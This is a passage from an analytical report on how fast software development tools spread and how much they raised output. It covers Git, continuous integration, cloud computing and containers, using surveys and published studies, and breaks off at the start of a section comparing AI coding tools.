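Fitting one logistic curve to all three points would have led to a worse mistake. That curve has a ceiling of about 46%, so a forecaster in 2014 could have concluded that Git had nearly finished growing, but its share in Stack Overflow's survey was 69% in 2017. This is the bias towards low ceilings that Wagenvoort found. The slow line from 2012 to 2014, with a ceiling of 100%, predicts 68% for 2017 and 92% for 2022. Both are within two points of Stack Overflow's figures, though this is partly luck because the earlier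 figures come from a different survey.

A more cautious estimate uses only the dates when Git passed 10% and 90%, not its growth rates. Git passed 10% between the Eclipse surveys of 2010 and 2011, and 90% between the Stack Overflow surveys of 2017 and 2021, so the 10-to-90 time was roughly six to eleven years. The estimate of 4.8 years, the only one available in 2012, is below this range. Someone with two or three early surveys of a new tool should therefore allow for a 10-to-90 time at least twice as long as the surveys imply. Git's history alone is not enough to tell how often this correction is needed. VS Code's early curve held up well for two more years, but VS Code was much easier for an individual to adopt than Git.

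Forecasting which product would win was even harder. In early 2010, the software consultant Martin Fowler asked colleagues at Thoughtworks to rate version control systems, and 65 of 99 rated Git the best or equal best (Fowler, 2010, *Vcs Survey*). At the time, fewer than 7% of respondents to the Eclipse survey mainly used Git. Enthusiasts' opinions were a good early sign that distributed systems would spread.

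Mercurial also did well in Fowler's survey. Of the 62 people with an opinion of it, 33 rated it the best or equal best and only two considered it a problem. But its share peaked at 4.6% in the Eclipse surveys, and only about 1% of Stack Overflow's respondents used it in 2022. Two of its core developers, quoted in *Beyond Git*, blame its defeat largely on the rise of GitHub and the Linux community's support for Git. A forecaster in 2010 could have correctly predicted that developers would adopt distributed version control but still picked the wrong product.

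### Switching together

Developers can't switch version control systems individually, as they can with editors, because a team has to share one history. Forrester described choosing a version control system as a commitment of at least seven to ten years, because moving is difficult and usually loses some of the team's records.

Open-source projects took up to 15 years to switch to Git. Linux adopted it in 2005, the GNOME desktop in 2009, the PostgreSQL database in 2010, the Python language in 2017 and the GCC compilers in 2020. In *VCS adoption in open source projects (2020-08)*, mpoquet (2020) compiled the histories of well-known projects by hand and found that Git had been the usual choice since 2008, while most older projects had switched by 2020. Some projects had switched systems more than once. Python used CVS, Subversion and Mercurial before Git.

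Other tools add to the pressure to switch to Git. By 2020, popular online services for automatically testing merged code worked only with Git, so a small project on another system had to run its own testing service. A programmer quoted in *Beyond Git* prefers Mercurial for personal projects but would choose Git for a new company, to avoid retraining new employees and arguing with them.

Large companies had the most code to move. InfoQ (2017) reports that Microsoft's Windows and Office teams stayed on an internal system from the early 2000s because the company considered a move too expensive. The Windows code had about 3.5 million files and took up 300 gigabytes in Git, and some ordinary Git commands would have taken hours or never finished. Microsoft therefore built software that downloaded files only when an engineer needed them. Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017) describes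 how about 2,000 engineers switched from the old system to Git over a weekend. Within two months, about 3,500 of the 4,000 Windows engineers had switched.

Adoption in such a company jumps when managers decide to move a team. A smooth curve can describe adoption across thousands of teams that move at different times, but it describes any single team poorly.

### What changed when developers used Git

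*How Do Centralized and Distributed Version Control Systems Impact Software Changes?* (Brindescu, Codoban and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 820 developers and analysed 358,300 commits from 132 open-source repositories. Of the repositories, 52 had always used Subversion, 51 had always used Git and 29 had switched from Subversion to Git. The study left out merges, changes to comments and other commits that didn't represent ordinary programming.

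The average commit changed 27 lines in the Git repositories, 32% fewer than the 40 in the Subversion ones. Git may encourage small commits, because developers can commit single lines instead of whole files and don't risk a conflict each time. But in the repositories that switched from Subversion to Git, the average fell only from 26 lines to 23, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those projects were already making smaller commits under Subversion than the average project that had always used Git, so the kind of project seems to explain more of the 32% than the tool does. Brindescu and colleagues suggest that teams carried their old habits to Git.

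The survey also found modest differences in habits. About 81% of developers on distributed systems split their changes into separate commits, compared with 68% on centralised ones. Around 20% of distributed users committed about once an hour, compared with 4% of centralised users, but two-thirds of each group committed several times a day. People who found distributed systems more natural most often credited a particular feature, such as local commits. Those who preferred centralised systems mostly mentioned habit and ease of use.

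These results suggest that commit counts are an unreliable measure of output. At the average commit sizes in the study, a Git project would record 47% more commits than a Subversion project that changed the same number of lines. The count also depends on whether developers combine several commits into one before sharing them, as 37% of those on distributed systems did.

For *Transition from Centralized to Decentralized Version Control Systems*, Muşlu, Bird and colleagues interviewed ten Microsoft developers who had changed systems within the same project, then surveyed 70 others. The developers wanted to work offline, save their work in small steps and move quickly between tasks. In the survey, 97% preferred frequent small check-ins to one large one, and 76% agreed that their centralised system made it hard to change tasks.

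They also met obstacles. Some 58% found distributed systems hard to learn, and only 39% thought their product would work in one without special preparation. One developer's first download took ten hours. Microsoft had built its code review and testing tools around the old systems, so some people did their work in Git and then copied it over by hand. Of 59 respondents who had switched, 12 had switched back, most often because of poor integration with other tools, scaling problems or colleagues who still used the old system. Muşlu and colleagues advise teams to switch together, because early adopters who work alone have to keep using both systems.

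Respondents who had used the new systems liked them. About 60% felt that they wrote code faster and 52% that they wrote more of it, but only 33% thought their code was more correct. Although 59% believed their changes reached the main branches sooner, none of the ten interviewees had noticed this. Respondents came from internal mailing lists about distributed version control, which probably attracted people who already favoured it.

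### Why the measured effect is so small

Brindescu and colleagues measured working habits and Muşlu and colleagues collected opinions, so neither study measured output. Microsoft came a little closer when it moved the Windows engineers to Git. It counted check-ins on the old system plus pull requests on Git, and the total stayed roughly level. This suggests that the move did not stop work, but a pull request may contain several check-ins' worth of changes, so output could have risen or fallen even though the total did not.

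Both studies also compared one version control system with another. Subversion users already had a shared history and automatic merging, so switching to Git could save them only the work that Subversion did not already save. The larger saving came when teams first stopped passing files around by hand. That change is very hard to study now because few professionals still work without version control, those who do are probably unusual, and teams that worked without it in the past left no commits to count.

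Comparisons are also harder when whole teams switch together, because nobody on the team is left to act as a control. Microsoft moved its Windows engineers in waves, which could have allowed a before-and-after comparison with the engineers still waiting as the control. That comparison would have needed a measure of finished work that meant the same thing in both systems.

Version control's most valuable benefits may also be ones that a count of code doesn't measure. It protects a team from the rare loss of a month's work, and it lets thousands of strangers contribute to a project like Linux, which might otherwise not exist in its present form. But many teams chose Git because their colleagues, hosting sites and testing services already used it. They would have had good reason to do so even if it made nobody faster, so its share of over 90% doesn't show how much it increased output.

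## Continuous integration

Teams that use version control can also practise continuous integration (CI), in which they merge changes often and a server builds and tests each one. Researchers have studied the effects of CI in more detail than those of compilers or version control, because public repositories show what a project merged before and after it adopted CI. Projects generally merged more changes after adopting CI, though it is unclear how much of the increase CI caused. Only about half of the projects delivered merged changes to users sooner.

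### One change, from commit to merge

When a developer commits a change and opens a pull request, the server merges the change into a separate test copy of the program. It then builds that copy and runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. It posts the result next to the pull request, usually as a green tick or a red cross. If the tests pass, other developers review the change and decide whether to merge it.

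*Usage, Costs, and Benefits of Continuous Integration in Open-Source Projects* (Hilton, Tunnell and colleagues, 2016) describes one change to RestKit, an open-source project. A developer who wanted to stop the program from creating duplicate objects made two commits and opened a pull request. The build failed because the change broke some tests, and a member of the project asked the developer to look into it. The developer's next commit failed too, but the one after that passed, and the member merged the change. Without CI, the member would have had to run the tests by hand or risk merging a fault that someone might have had to find weeks later among many other people's changes.

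The average build in the study took about eight minutes. Maintaining CI took little work, since the typical project edited its CI settings 12 times in its whole history. Computing can be expensive for a very large company, and a Google manager told the researchers that it cost Google millions of dollars. For most projects, the main burden is writing tests. Without tests, CI can check only whether the program builds.

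### From a practice to a service

The software engineer Grady Booch described continuous integration (CI) in 1991 as producing working versions of a program at regular intervals. Extreme programming, a method from the late 1990s that has teams work in short cycles, made it a core practice. The idea became more popular after Martin Fowler wrote about it in 2000, and CruiseControl, the first CI server, came out in 2001. Companies usually ran such servers on their own machines, as many still do with Jenkins, a later CI server originally called Hudson.

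Travis CI, founded in 2011, offered CI as an online service, which cheap rented servers had made practical. A project on GitHub could adopt it by adding a settings file to its repository. In August 2019 GitHub added CI to GitHub Actions, its own automation service, so projects no longer needed a second company to test their code.

### How many projects use CI

Hilton and colleagues found that 40% of 34,544 popular open-source projects on GitHub used at least one of five online CI services. The true share using CI was higher, because their search missed projects that ran their own servers. The study came 25 years after Booch's description, 15 years after CruiseControl and five years after Travis CI, so the lead time for CI, like that for version control, depends heavily on the starting date.

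Popular projects were far more likely to use CI. The researchers ranked the projects by GitHub stars and divided them into 64 equal groups. CI use was 70% in the most popular group and 23% in the least popular. It also varied by programming language, from 67% for Scala and 65% for Ruby to 20% for Objective-C. Half of the projects that adopted CI did so within about a year of starting, when they had little existing code to prepare for it.

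The researchers also emailed developers at the 1,000 most popular projects, and 92% of the 442 who replied used CI. At least 62% of the 1,000 projects used it, so popularity explains some of the difference between 92% and 40%, but CI users were probably also more willing to answer. Only 35 respondents did not use CI. Of these, 47% said their project's developers didn't know enough about it, 44% had no automated tests and 35% didn't commit often enough to make it worthwhile. About a fifth said CI took too much effort to maintain, and 6% thought their project already did enough testing. Just over half of the 35 expected to use CI on their next project.

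Later counts cover only Travis CI. *Studying the Impact of Adopting Continuous Integration on the Delivery Time* (Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza, 2018) found that 59% of 3,000 popular projects had used it by late 2016. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (Santos, da Costa and Kulesza, 2022) found that 65% of 3,143 established projects had used it. Both counts leave out projects that used only GitHub Actions or another service, so the small difference between them doesn't show that CI had almost stopped spreading. They also come from different sets of projects, so they cannot give a reliable 10-to-90 time.

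### Merged changes and reported bugs

Companies' own accounts of CI were often enthusiastic. One group at HP reportedly cut its development costs by 78%, but it had also adopted a more flexible way of planning. A Microsoft team estimated that CI could reduce the overhead of checking in code by 40%. A developer who spends 5% of the week on that overhead would save only 2% of the week.

*Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues, 2015) compared the year before adoption with the year after in 246 projects that used Travis CI. The model adjusted for each project's age, size, popularity, team size and amount of test code. With CI, projects merged 20.5% more pull requests a month (margin of error about 10% to 33%) from core developers, who have the authority to accept changes. The number merged from outside contributors didn't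 change significantly. Based on the model's coefficients, rejections fell by about 30% for core developers and 21% for outside contributors.

Core developers also reported 48% more bugs after adoption, in the 42 projects that labelled bug reports consistently. This could be a benefit, since tests are supposed to reveal existing faults. Reports from users didn't change significantly, and Vasilescu and colleagues concluded that quality had not suffered. However, the estimate for users' reports is compatible with anything from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 76%, so the data are too sparse to rule out much worse quality.

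The rise in merged pull requests may also overstate the rise in finished work. Core developers can often add code to a project without a pull request. If CI encouraged them to use pull requests so that the server would test their code first, the count would rise even if they wrote no more code. Core developers did account for a growing share of pull requests in these projects, although the study doesn't show why.

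The 20.5% estimate applies only to projects that kept using CI. Vasilescu and colleagues found 918 projects that used Travis CI, but included only those that had tested most of their new pull requests with it and had enough history before and after adoption. This excluded projects that set up CI and then neglected it, so applying the estimate to every project with a CI server would ignore the assimilation gap.

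### Which projects adopt CI

Projects that adopt CI differ from other projects even before they adopt it. Hilton and colleagues found that projects with CI released an average of 0.54 versions a month, 2.25 times the 0.24 released by projects without it. Before adopting CI, the same projects released 0.34 versions a month, so their own rate rose by 59%, and a third of the difference between users and non-users existed before adoption.

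Comparing projects with their own past removes differences that stay constant, but not those that change over time. A project that suddenly attracts many contributors has more changes to check, so it has more reason to set up CI, but its merged pull requests would have risen even without CI. Vasilescu and colleagues acknowledged that some projects may have adopted CI because interest in them was high, or because they already cared about quality. Their model includes measures of popularity, but these only roughly indicate how much work people want to contribute. The estimate of CI's effect, 20.5%, is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

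### Why faster merging may not bring faster delivery

A merged change usually reaches users only when the project releases a new version. Bernardo and colleagues studied this wait using 162,653 pull requests from 87 projects that had adopted Travis CI. After adoption, the time from merging to release changed significantly in 72 projects but shortened in only 37 of them, or about 51%. The time from submission to merging changed significantly in 63 projects and lengthened in 46 of those.

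The median number of pull requests delivered in each release rose from 9.2 to 31.7 after the projects adopted CI. The number of releases didn't change significantly, with a median of 12 a year before CI and 10 afterwards. This may differ from Hilton and colleagues' result because they compared averages, which a few projects with very frequent releases can raise, while Bernardo and colleagues compared medians and left out preview versions.

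The median number of contributors per release also rose, from 4.4 to 11.2, so the number of pull requests per contributor rose only from about 2.1 to 2.8. The per-contributor figures are rough because they come from dividing one median by another. Bernardo and colleagues doubted that the extra contributors explained the growth, since projects with more contributors per release did not deliver significantly more pull requests. Even so, output per contributor clearly rose by much less than the threefold increase in project output.

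Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, repeated the analysis and added two groups: 54 other projects that had adopted CI, and 28 similar projects that, as far as they could tell, had never used it. They gave each of the 28 a hypothetical adoption date 38% of the way through its life, the average point at which the original projects had adopted CI. The table gives the share of projects that became faster, among those with a significant change.

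| Projects | Faster from merging to release | Faster from submission to merging |
|---|---|---|
| Original 87, analysed again | 48% | 29% |
| 54 new adopters | 58% | 20% |
| 28 without CI | 59% | 28% |

Projects without CI became faster or slower at merging in much the same proportions as projects with it, so the results give no reason to think CI slowed merging. But the group without CI is small, and its 59% figure could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction through chance alone, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

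Guo and Leitner found that the wait for a release depended mainly on when a change was merged. A change that just missed a release had to wait for the next one, whether or not a CI server had tested it. Suppose a project releases every 30 days, so the average merged change waits 15 days. Hilton and colleagues found that the median pull request with a CI result was merged 1.6 hours sooner than the median one without. If every change were merged 1.6 hours sooner, only about one in 450 would make an earlier release. The rest would reach users on the same day as before, and their measured wait would be 1.6 hours longer because it starts at merging.

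Pull requests per release showed a clearer difference, rising significantly in both groups that adopted CI but not in the control group. This is better evidence for CI than a comparison with no control group, though a moderate rise could easily go undetected in a group of 28 projects. It also doesn't show whether CI allowed projects to grow or growing projects chose CI.

### Open-source and company projects

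Companies may benefit less from CI than open-source projects do. *Characterizing The Influence of Continuous Integration* (Rahman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compared 150 open-source projects with 123 proprietary projects from a single company. After adopting CI, the typical open-source project more than doubled its monthly commits per programmer. The average share of issues (reported problems and requests) that open-source projects closed each month rose from 13% to 31%, and the share of bugs from 3% to 15%. None of these measures rose significantly in the company's projects. Collaboration, measured by how often programmers edited each other's code, rose in both groups.

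Rahman and colleagues suggest that the company's programmers committed too rarely to get much feedback from the server. They also cite earlier research that found that one or a few people often do at least 80% of the work on proprietary projects. Testing other people's changes automatically would not help such a project much.

Open-source projects also have more to gain from automatic checks, because they receive code from strangers. But the study had no control group, and its open-source projects were young, having started in 2014 or later. Young projects that become popular often attract more contributors and close more issues with or without CI. The proprietary results come from a single company, so they are weak evidence of how often CI fails to help firms in general. They are still a reason not to assume that a gain measured on GitHub will appear inside a company.

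### The practice and the server

A team can run a CI server without integrating its work continuously. Suppose three developers spend a month on separate branches and the server tests each branch every day. All the tests may pass, but nobody will learn until the end of the month whether the three sets of changes work together. Researchers use the term "CI theater" for projects that have a server but neglect the habits that make it useful. In a study of 1,270 open-source projects that used Travis CI, about 60% didn't follow proper CI practices. Some committed rarely or tested little of their code, and 85% had left some builds broken for more than four days.

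Santos and colleagues tested whether these habits matter in 90 active projects with a CI server. Projects that made commits and ran builds on more days of the month also merged more pull requests. The relationship was weaker but still significant for merged pull requests per developer. How long builds took, how often they failed and how quickly developers fixed them had almost no relationship with the number of pull requests merged.

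The link with commits and builds is partly automatic, because pull requests contain commits and trigger builds. A busy project will have many of all three even if CI does nothing for it. The results for bugs have the same problem. Projects whose builds failed less often had fewer bug reports, but so did projects that took longer to fix a broken build. Santos and colleagues suspect that the slow projects were less active and had fewer people reporting bugs.

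It is still reasonable to expect good habits to matter more than the server, since the server can only run the tests developers have written on the code they submit. But the evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Studies that count every project with a CI settings file as a user mix committed teams with careless ones, so they probably underestimate how much CI helps teams that use it well.

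### What 101 studies add up to

*The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 101 studies published between 2003 and 2019. Only 38 made claims about the effects of CI. Eleven papers linked CI to higher productivity or efficiency, while one found that teams with more CI and testing felt less productive. That paper surveyed just 68 developers and did not independently measure their output.

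Few of the studies could separate the effect of CI from the effect of the kind of project that adopts it, so eleven papers against one is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers counted only five of the 38 studies as having a control or comparison group. Those five did not include the studies led by Hilton, Vasilescu, Bernardo or Rahman. The first three of these still scored 10 out of 11 for quality, because a control group was worth only one point.

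Many studies also failed to establish whether their subjects practised CI. Of the 101 studies, 43 applied none of the seven criteria the reviewers looked for, such as frequent merging or automated tests. Most of the 43 relied on interviews, surveys or other sources rather than project data, but they could still have asked people what they meant by CI.

The reviewers also found conflicting results on merging times. Two studies, including the one by Hilton and colleagues, found that pull requests with CI merged faster, while Bernardo and colleagues found that merging usually slowed after adoption. A fourth study followed 77 projects and found that merging slowed as projects matured, with no apparent effect from CI. That slowdown would explain much of the conflict, because Hilton and colleagues compared pull requests with and without a CI result, whereas Bernardo and colleagues compared earlier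 pull requests with later ones, when the projects were older and busier.

Some of the papers on productivity counted merged pull requests or the amount of code produced, some estimated the time saved, and others asked developers for their impressions. Because these measures differ, and a team could improve on any of them without delivering more finished work, the results of the eleven favourable papers cannot be averaged into a single output gain for CI.

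## Cloud computing and containers

Cloud computing means renting servers, storage and software over the internet. Services such as Travis CI run on rented servers, but the cloud has also spread to firms that write no software. Economists have measured its effect on whole firms, using sales and productivity instead of commits. They mostly found gains, though many firms needed years to get the full benefit. Much less is known about the effect of containers.

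### What each one replaces

A firm that owns its servers has to guess how busy its busiest hour will be, then buy and maintain enough machines to handle it, although many will sit idle most of the time. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006. Customers can now start a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, within seconds, and they pay until they shut it down. *Head in the cloud* (McMillan, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a promotion in which Pizza Hut offered 10,000 free pizzas in Australia, expecting orders to arrive over two hours. Customers claimed them all in 70 seconds, and the ordering system coped only because it ran on the cloud.

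Somebody still has to set up a rented machine. A program may need a particular version of a programming language, a dozen libraries of other people's code and the right settings. A program that works on the developer's laptop may fail on a server that differs in any of these. With Docker, which came out in 2013, the developer lists everything the program needs in a text file. Docker uses the list to build an image, a frozen copy of the program and everything it needs to run. Any suitable machine can then start a container from that image. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so they start faster and take up less space than virtual machines, which each have their own.

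Large systems may need hundreds of containers. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, manages them across many machines. If a team requests 20 copies of a program, for example, Kubernetes assigns them to machines and replaces any that fail.

The ideas behind both tools predate these products. The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility, and Linux could isolate programs from one another years before Docker made this easy. Lead times that start in 2006 and 2013 are therefore measured from the release of usable products.

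### Cloud adoption by firms

The share of EU enterprises that pay for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to Eurostat survey data reported in The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* (2026). On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, these shares have log-odds of −1.53 and 0.11, so the growth rate is 0.149 per year. At that rate, adoption takes 29.5 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with six to eleven years for Git. On the same curve, adoption would have reached 10% in mid-2009, about three years after Amazon's first cloud services, and would reach 90% in 2039.

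This estimate assumes that every enterprise will eventually pay for the cloud, including builders and hotels that may have little use for it. A ceiling of 80% would shorten the 10-to-90 time to 25 years, and a ceiling of 60% would shorten it to 17. But a low ceiling is unlikely, because 79% of enterprises in Finland already pay and because the figure for the whole EU in 2023, 45.3%, fits a 100% ceiling with the same growth rate before and after that year. With a 60% ceiling, the rate must have nearly doubled after 2023, from 0.22 to 0.43, when adoption was already close to its limit.

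The Eurostat figure of 53% also counts firms that only have their email hosted. Among the enterprises that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85% used them for email, 28% rented computing power for their own software and 26% used platforms for developing, testing or deploying applications. The last two groups make up only about 15% and 14% of all enterprises. These shares are a better starting point than 53% for estimating how many firms use the cloud as a developer tool.

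Counting email raises the level of adoption, but its effect on the speed is less clear. If 28% of cloud customers had also rented computing power in 2014, the share of enterprises renting it would have grown from 5% to 15%. The 10-to-90 time would then be about 40 years with a ceiling of 100%, or 30 years if only 30% of enterprises will ever need it. *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024) excludes email from its count of cloud users among French firms. Their share rose from 26.5% in 2015 to about 33% in 2017, which also implies a 10-to-90 time of about 30 years. Two surveys so close together give only a rough estimate, but they provide no sign that counting email made cloud adoption look slower than it was.

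The country matters more. McMillan and colleagues report that the share of Australian businesses paying for cloud services rose from 19.4% in 2013–14 to 55.4% in 2019–20. A similar rise took EU firms eleven years instead of six. The Australian figures imply a 10-to-90 time of 16 years. Firm size also matters. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports adoption of 85% among large businesses and 52% among small and medium-sized ones. Since most enterprises are small and few write software, 29.5 years is a poor base rate for a tool aimed at developers.

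Many adopters also used the cloud lightly. Among Australian firms with at least 200 employees, only a quarter used it for processing power, and the smallest firms were little more than a quarter as likely to do so. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, described adoption as "more broad than deep". ITIF (2021) put the cloud's share of global spending on information technology at 7.2%.

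### Who answers container surveys

Container adoption is measured as a share of developers, and changes in the surveys have badly distorted the figures. *State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 12,500 people in 100 countries. The research firm SlashData produced it with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes. Its container figures cover only backend developers, who work on code that runs on servers. In early 2026, 40% of them had used containers in the past year and 27% had used Kubernetes.

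Earlier editions had put container use above 60% since 2020. The drop came mostly from a new definition of backend developers, which now includes people who build the server side of websites and often use ready-made services. SlashData estimates that the figure would be 58% under the old definition. Some developers may also use containers without knowing it, because many companies now have internal platforms that package and run programs automatically. A developer who deploys only through such a platform may answer "no" when asked about containers.

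Stack Overflow's opt-in survey covers programmers of all kinds. In 2024, 59% of professional developers and 54% of all respondents used Docker, according to Docker's own summary, *Stack Overflow Developer Survey*. The figure for all respondents rose 17 points the next year. Stack Overflow, quoted by AWSInsider (2025), attributed part of the increase to merging some technology categories in the questionnaire.

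The surveys show at most that Docker reached about half of Stack Overflow's respondents within 11 years of its release. A line through the 2024 and 2025 figures gives a 10-to-90 time of six years, but it cannot be right because it puts Docker's 10% mark in late 2020, when more than 60% of SlashData's backend developers already used containers. Estimating Docker's lead time and 10-to-90 time would require earlier surveys that asked the same question of the same kind of respondents.

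### Fibre broadband and young firms

Firms that move to the cloud may already be growing faster than others. To account for this, *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, uses fibre broadband as an instrumental variable. It covers 8,251 UK firms, with data from 2008, before any of them used the cloud, and from 2013 and 2015.

Between 2009 and 2014, engineers upgraded many British telephone exchanges to fibre. This made uploading data much faster and the cloud more useful, but the advantage shrank with distance and mostly disappeared about a kilometre from the exchange. Some exchange sites date from the 19th century, so firms were unlikely to have chosen their addresses with fibre in mind. An upgrade raised the chance that a firm next to the exchange used the cloud by about ten percentage points, and that increase shrank by about three points per kilometre from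 the exchange.

DeStefano and colleagues predicted each firm's cloud use from its access to fibre and its distance from the exchange. They then estimated how firms' size and productivity changed with predicted cloud use. The table shows their results converted into percentage changes over the study period.

| Outcome | Firms up to 10 years old in 2008 | Older firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +155% | +14% (not significant) |
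| Sales | +180% | +41% (not significant) |
| Sales per worker | +130% | +89% |

For young firms, the effect on employment is equivalent to 14.3% a year for seven years. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so even a large percentage increase could mean only a few more employees.

Firm age clearly made a difference to growth but much less to productivity, even though DeStefano and colleagues describe the productivity gains of older firms as weaker. When they let the effect of cloud adoption vary continuously with age, it fell significantly for employment and sales but not for sales per worker. In another test, firms more than 30 years old gained almost as much in sales per worker as the youngest group.

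Young firms probably grew more because the cloud spared them a large initial investment when they had little money. Older firms had already bought servers and software. Those that adopted the cloud cut their information technology investment per employee by 48%, and the instrumental-variable results suggest that the cloud led them to close more sites and open fewer. Across the three years of data, 24% of older firms adopted the cloud, compared with 17% of young firms, so adoption rates alone would have suggested that the cloud mattered more to older firms.

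The size of the productivity gains is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for young firms runs from about 11% to 375%. Comparisons using the same firms and controls, but not the fibre instrument, gave gains of 23% for young firms and 12% for older ones. Both sets of estimates could be right, because the instrument measures the effect only on firms that adopted because of fibre, and those firms may have had unusually large gains to make. Expecting the average firm to double its sales per worker would be a mistake.

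The larger estimates also depend on the assumption that fibre helped firms only through the cloud, but it might have helped in other ways, such as by making video calls easier. DeStefano and colleagues found little evidence that fibre increased online selling or the use of several other technologies, and employment at firms more than a kilometre away did not rise after an upgrade. These checks make other explanations less likely but cannot rule them out.

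Evidence from France is partly consistent with this. Caldarola and Fontanelli estimated the cloud's effect on firm growth using lightning strikes, which damage networks and slow the spread of good broadband. They found that the cloud increased growth more for smaller firms than for larger ones, even after accounting for firm age.

### Four years of learning

In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025) measured how well firms used the processors they rented. Their data covered more than a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one cloud provider between 2017 and 2023.

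Their measure compares the capacity a firm rented with the least it could have rented for the same work. Processors contain cores, which can work independently, and providers charge more for machines with more cores. In one of the paper's examples, a firm rents three machines:

- A two-core machine runs for ten hours without doing anything, so the firm needed none of its 20 core-hours.
- A four-core machine runs for five hours but never needs more than one core. A two-core machine, the smallest available, would have used 10 core-hours instead of 20.
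- An eight-core machine runs for ten hours and needs six cores at its busiest. No smaller machine would do, so the firm needed all 80 core-hours.

The firm rented 120 core-hours and needed 90, so its efficiency was 75%. Brand and colleagues judged each machine by its busiest periods over seven days, so low usage at night did not lower a firm's score. The average firm scored 60%.

Efficiency rose by 33% in a firm's first year on the cloud, 4% in the second and 1% in the third, and then levelled off. After four years, firms were 44% more efficient than when they started, so about three-quarters of the improvement came in the first year. Brand and colleagues followed groups of firms that joined in different years and kept only those that stayed throughout, so the departure of wasteful firms cannot explain the rise. General improvements in the cloud cannot explain it either, because experienced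 firms hardly improved over the same months.

A firm that rents servers has to learn new habits, because an idle rented server adds to the bill every hour, while one the firm owns costs little to leave on. The engineers who start the machines often don't see the bill. Firms with above-average efficiency shut down 37% of abandoned machines on the first day the machines were idle, compared with 18% at other firms.

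Experience with the cloud also transferred poorly within firms. When a new division began using the cloud, it started out less efficient than the rest of the firm and had to improve by itself. Outside help may speed up this learning. Retana et al. (2017) studied 22,179 firms that bought cloud services between 2009 and 2012, and found that those with full technical support used the service about 35% more and deployed it more efficiently. Some of the difference persisted after firms dropped the support, which suggests that they had learned from it.

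These efficiency gains lower a firm's costs rather than raise its output. A firm that becomes 44% more efficient can do the same computing with 31% less rented capacity. If processors make up 5% of its costs, it saves about 1.5% of its total costs. The measure also doesn't account for badly written code or what the firm earns from its computing, so it is much better evidence of how long learning takes than of what the cloud is worth.

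### Sales at large US firms

Wang Jin, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used job advertisements to find out when US public companies adopted the cloud. Companies rarely report their cloud spending separately, and some keep their choice of provider secret, but they have to advertise for people with cloud skills. Jin searched more than 200 million advertisements and dated each company's adoption from its first advertisement for such skills, according to Eastwood in *Cloud adoption linked to stronger firm performance*.

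Jin then compared sales changes at adopters with those at other firms. *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* links adoption to about 6.9% higher sales in the long run, with the effect growing over time. Jin also estimated a positive effect using several other statistical methods. Still, a company may advertise for cloud engineers because it is about to launch a product or expand, in which case some of the extra sales would have come anyway. Identifying adopters by their job ads also misses firms that trained existing staff or hired a contractor, and counting those firms as non-adopters would make the effect look too small.

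The 6.9% figure is for public companies, which are mostly large and established, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the much larger gains in Britain. In ordinary comparisons by DeStefano and colleagues, older UK firms that used the cloud had about 8% higher sales. A gain of several per cent is therefore a more reasonable starting point for an established firm than the instrumental-variable estimates.

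### The missing measurements for containers

No comparable measurement of output appears to exist for containers. National statistics offices ask firms about the cloud, but the container surveys record only what developers use. Teams also tend to adopt containers while making other changes, such as moving to the cloud, automating their releases or splitting one large program into many small services. A later rise in output therefore could not be credited to containers alone.

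Researchers could still use public repositories to compare projects before and after they adopted Docker, with a control group. A project's Dockerfile shows when it adopted Docker, just as a settings file shows when it adopted CI. Until someone does this, a forecaster can only estimate how much work containers might save. If a team spends 4% of its time setting up machines and containers halve that, its output would rise by about 2%. This estimate leaves out any benefit from more frequent releases or fewer failures, which might be larger than the benefit of the time saved.

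### The wait for the full benefit

Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency or Innovation?*, found that firms' financial performance declined for years after they adopted the cloud, then recovered. The decline was steeper when firms combined adoption with innovation. Romanko (2021), in *Digital opportunity*, found no immediate effect on productivity among UK firms and attributed this to the time firms needed to learn.

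One reason is that a firm moving to the cloud may pay for its old servers and the new service at once. It may also have to retrain staff and change how it works, much as factories had to before electric motors raised their productivity. Some firms may never benefit. McMillan and colleagues cite a 2013–14 survey in which about 15% of Australian cloud users reported no benefits, and their own analysis suggests that adoption made some firms worse off, though they call this result fragile.

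These delays matter most for tools that spread quickly, because most of their users are beginners. When a tool is halfway to its ceiling, its growth rate determines what share of its users started recently. If nobody stops using the tool, about 29% of users would have less than four years' experience at the EU's growth rate for the cloud, 0.149 per year, compared with 96% at VS Code's rate of about 1.0.

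Suppose users of both tools improve as the firms studied by Brand and colleagues did, by 33% in the first year and 44% after four. At the halfway point, the average user of the slow tool would have gained about 41%, and the average user of the fast one about 28%. A study of the fast tool at that point could measure its current effect correctly and still miss more than a third of the eventual gain.

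## How fast AI coding tools have spread compared with earlier tools

Well over 10% of developers were using AI coding tools within two years of GitHub Copilot's release in 2021, whereas Git took five to six years to reach that share. After that, AI tools spread at about the same speed as Git. Individual AI products have gained and lost users much faster than AI tools as a whole. Most developers still rarely or never let an agent work entirely on its own.

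### From completion to agents

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and began selling it a year later. It worked inside a developer's editor and suggested the next few lines of code. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and developers could paste code into it and ask questions.

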